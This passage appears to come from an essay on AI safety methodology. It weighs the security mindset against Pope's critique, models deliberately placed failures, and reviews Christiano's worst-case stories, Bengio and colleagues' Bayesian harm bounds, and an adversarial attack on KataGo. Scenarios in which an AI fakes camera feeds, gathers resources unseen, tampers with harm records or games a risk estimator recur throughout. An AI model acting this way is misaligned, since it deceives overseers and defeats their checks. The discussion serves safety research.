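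Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their restriction is the reverse of the one in the backdoor game. In the backdoor game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is chosen at random. In their setting, the attacker may choose the trigger, but nature determines the inputs and the correct answers. Each defence needs something the attacker doesn't control. Their restriction is more suitable for a deceptive model, which might well choose the inputs on which it misbehaves. However, nobody knows of a similarly simple structure in the correct answers to most questions people ask a language model.

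### Whether training produces an opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a security mindset in AI safety, wants designers to ask how a system will break before they ask how it will work. In his view, an AI isn't an adversary if everything goes right, and the first line of defence is to build one that doesn't want to do harm. But a powerful optimiser may find possibilities that its designers missed. For example, an agent built to maximise the signal on its reward channel would do best by seizing the channel from its programmers, even without malice. Yudkowsky therefore treats even a far-fetched failure as a sign that the design is wrong, and asks whether an AI would still be safe if it knew everything and could do anything.

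Quintin Pope, a critic of this view, replies that security is an unusual field because attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a method for training good values into a model, so if the method works 99% of the time, Pope considers the problem nearly solved. He accepts that users attack deployed models but says that the models don't try to jailbreak themselves. He adds that people also break under some conditions, such as torture, and that the important question is whether a person or a model seeks out such conditions or avoids them.

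Pope is right that a flaw is less dangerous if nothing is looking for it. But the 99% describes training runs, and a failed run could produce a single model that makes all million decisions. Take a prior over types of adversary in which the model places its failures deliberately with probability 1% and otherwise fails at random. The average number of critical failures is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1,

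a hundred times the figure for random failures alone. The two kinds of failure contribute equally when the probability of a deliberate adversary is about 1 in 10,000. If the adversary can hit only one critical decision on average, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. Pope's argument would need to justify a probability below these levels before developers could ignore deliberate failures in this example.

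*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, separates two questions that this dispute tends to combine: whether a system can exploit the models that help train or check it, and whether it has an incentive to. The incentive is high when a learned reward model scores the system's answers, because training rewards anything that gets a high score. Training a system to imitate human examples creates little incentive. The "adversary" may just be gradient descent, which can exploit a flawed reward model without any plan. So training can search for flaws even if Pope is right that no one is plotting, though this doesn't show that the finished model will choose its failures in use.

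FAR.AI's researchers also found that a system with strong average performance can still have weaknesses that a search can find. They trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of their games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the standard of evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expected evidence for the claim in its title but found "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies.

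### Christiano's worst-case method

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes another way to use worst cases. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, looks for any plausible story in which it produces such an AI, and changes or drops the method if he finds one. He also rejects methods that would make an AI uncompetitive.

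One method is to train an AI to predict what cameras will show after each possible plan, and have people rate the predicted videos. Christiano describes a way this could fail, in which the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that gathers resources in ways they can't see, then uses those resources to fake the camera images. He thinks this is likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and for his purposes it only has to be plausible.

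The worst case here covers unknown facts about what neural networks learn, without assuming that they learn to be hostile. Christiano uses it because thinking of one failure is often quicker than finding out how an algorithm usually behaves, and because an algorithm that survives every failure story doesn't depend on what future AI looks like. He put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25–50%. If the search fails, he hopes to at least identify simple cases in which misalignment seems unavoidable.

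The method depends heavily on what counts as "plausible", and Christiano concedes that this makes the problem imprecise. Still, a story can turn out to be implausible. In one of his, an AI simulated the world in terms of atoms, which proved impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. A revised story with a less detailed but still alien model brought the problem back. If every method looks doomed and a story contradicts a known fact about the world, Christiano is willing to add that fact as an assumption and rule the story out.

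Others want researchers to start with a concrete threat model. Plans for a scaled-up version of current systems could differ from plans for an AI that writes and runs its own programs, or for a superintelligence with limited computing power. Requiring safety against an AI with unlimited computing power could rule out methods that would work on the systems people build, just as requiring security against an unlimited adversary rules out every pseudorandom generator. The risk of starting with a concrete threat model is that developers keep using a method after a model becomes more capable than the method was designed to handle.

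### Bayesian bounds on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, allow for uncertainty about the world without treating every conceivable danger as equally credible. They give prior beliefs to the defender, whereas privacy research gives them to a Bayesian adversary. They imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' predictions can hide a danger that only the correct member sees. Trusting the most worried member would be safe, but would give a veto even to members whose theories are very unlikely given the evidence.

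Under their rule, only theories that remain credible can rule out an action. The rule rests on a theorem that, with 95% confidence, the probability Bayesian updating assigns to the true theory never falls below 5% of its starting value, however much data arrives. If there are ten theories and each starts at 10%, the true one stays at 0.5% or above. The system ranks the theories by current probability and keeps each one whose probability is more than a chosen share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is below 0.5%, the true theory stays in the set with at least 95% confidence. As long as it does, the highest risk that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on the real risk.

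This bound holds for all actions and times at once, so an agent can't defeat it by waiting for the right moment. But it holds only if the true theory was on the list from the start. The rule also becomes more cautious as the list grows. For example, with 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.005%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The rule blocked almost every action when α was very small, but few when α was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. Even a rule that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

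With a large α, the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem promised, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The errors fell where they mattered most, even though nobody placed them there deliberately.

A practical version would need a neural network to approximate the calculation, and the network's errors would bring back the original problem. If it underestimates the risk of one action in 10,000, an agent that searches a million candidates has about 100 mistakes to choose from. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" also fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. The proposed rule can keep both theories in the set, so it can block the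 first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### Evidence that could change minds

If failures are random, the chance that two or more of the 100 fall on the ten critical decisions is about one in two million. Finding two would be strong evidence against randomness, but critical decisions may just be harder. To check this, researchers would have to compare the failure rate on critical decisions with the rate on equally hard decisions where little is at stake. If the model still failed more often on critical decisions, and the gap grew when it had reason to think it was in real use, Pope's position would be hard to defend.

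The opposite result would be weaker evidence, since a model that recognises tests would also show no excess. Barnett and colleagues' complaint is persuasive here. Advocates of the security mindset could answer it by naming in advance the results that would lower their estimate of the danger. One such result could come from an experiment in which some researchers secretly train models to choose where they fail, and others try to identify those models from their weights and training history. If the searchers reliably found these models and nothing similar in ordinary ones, there would be less reason to worry about hidden opponents, at least for models of that size.

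Christiano's method needs a different kind of evidence. Showing that a failure is rare doesn't refute it, because it doesn't depend on its failure stories being likely. A proof that networks trained in a certain way can't learn the kind of model a story requires would rule out that story, and a simple case that defeats every competitive method would show that the original aim was too ambitious. The most useful test of Bengio and colleagues' bounds would be to train agents specifically to get harmful actions past the approximate risk estimator, since an estimator with a low average error could still fail. For those who want concrete threat models, the most useful evidence is regular measurement of whether new models can recognise tests and critical decisions, because a method designed for models that can't do this has to change once they can.
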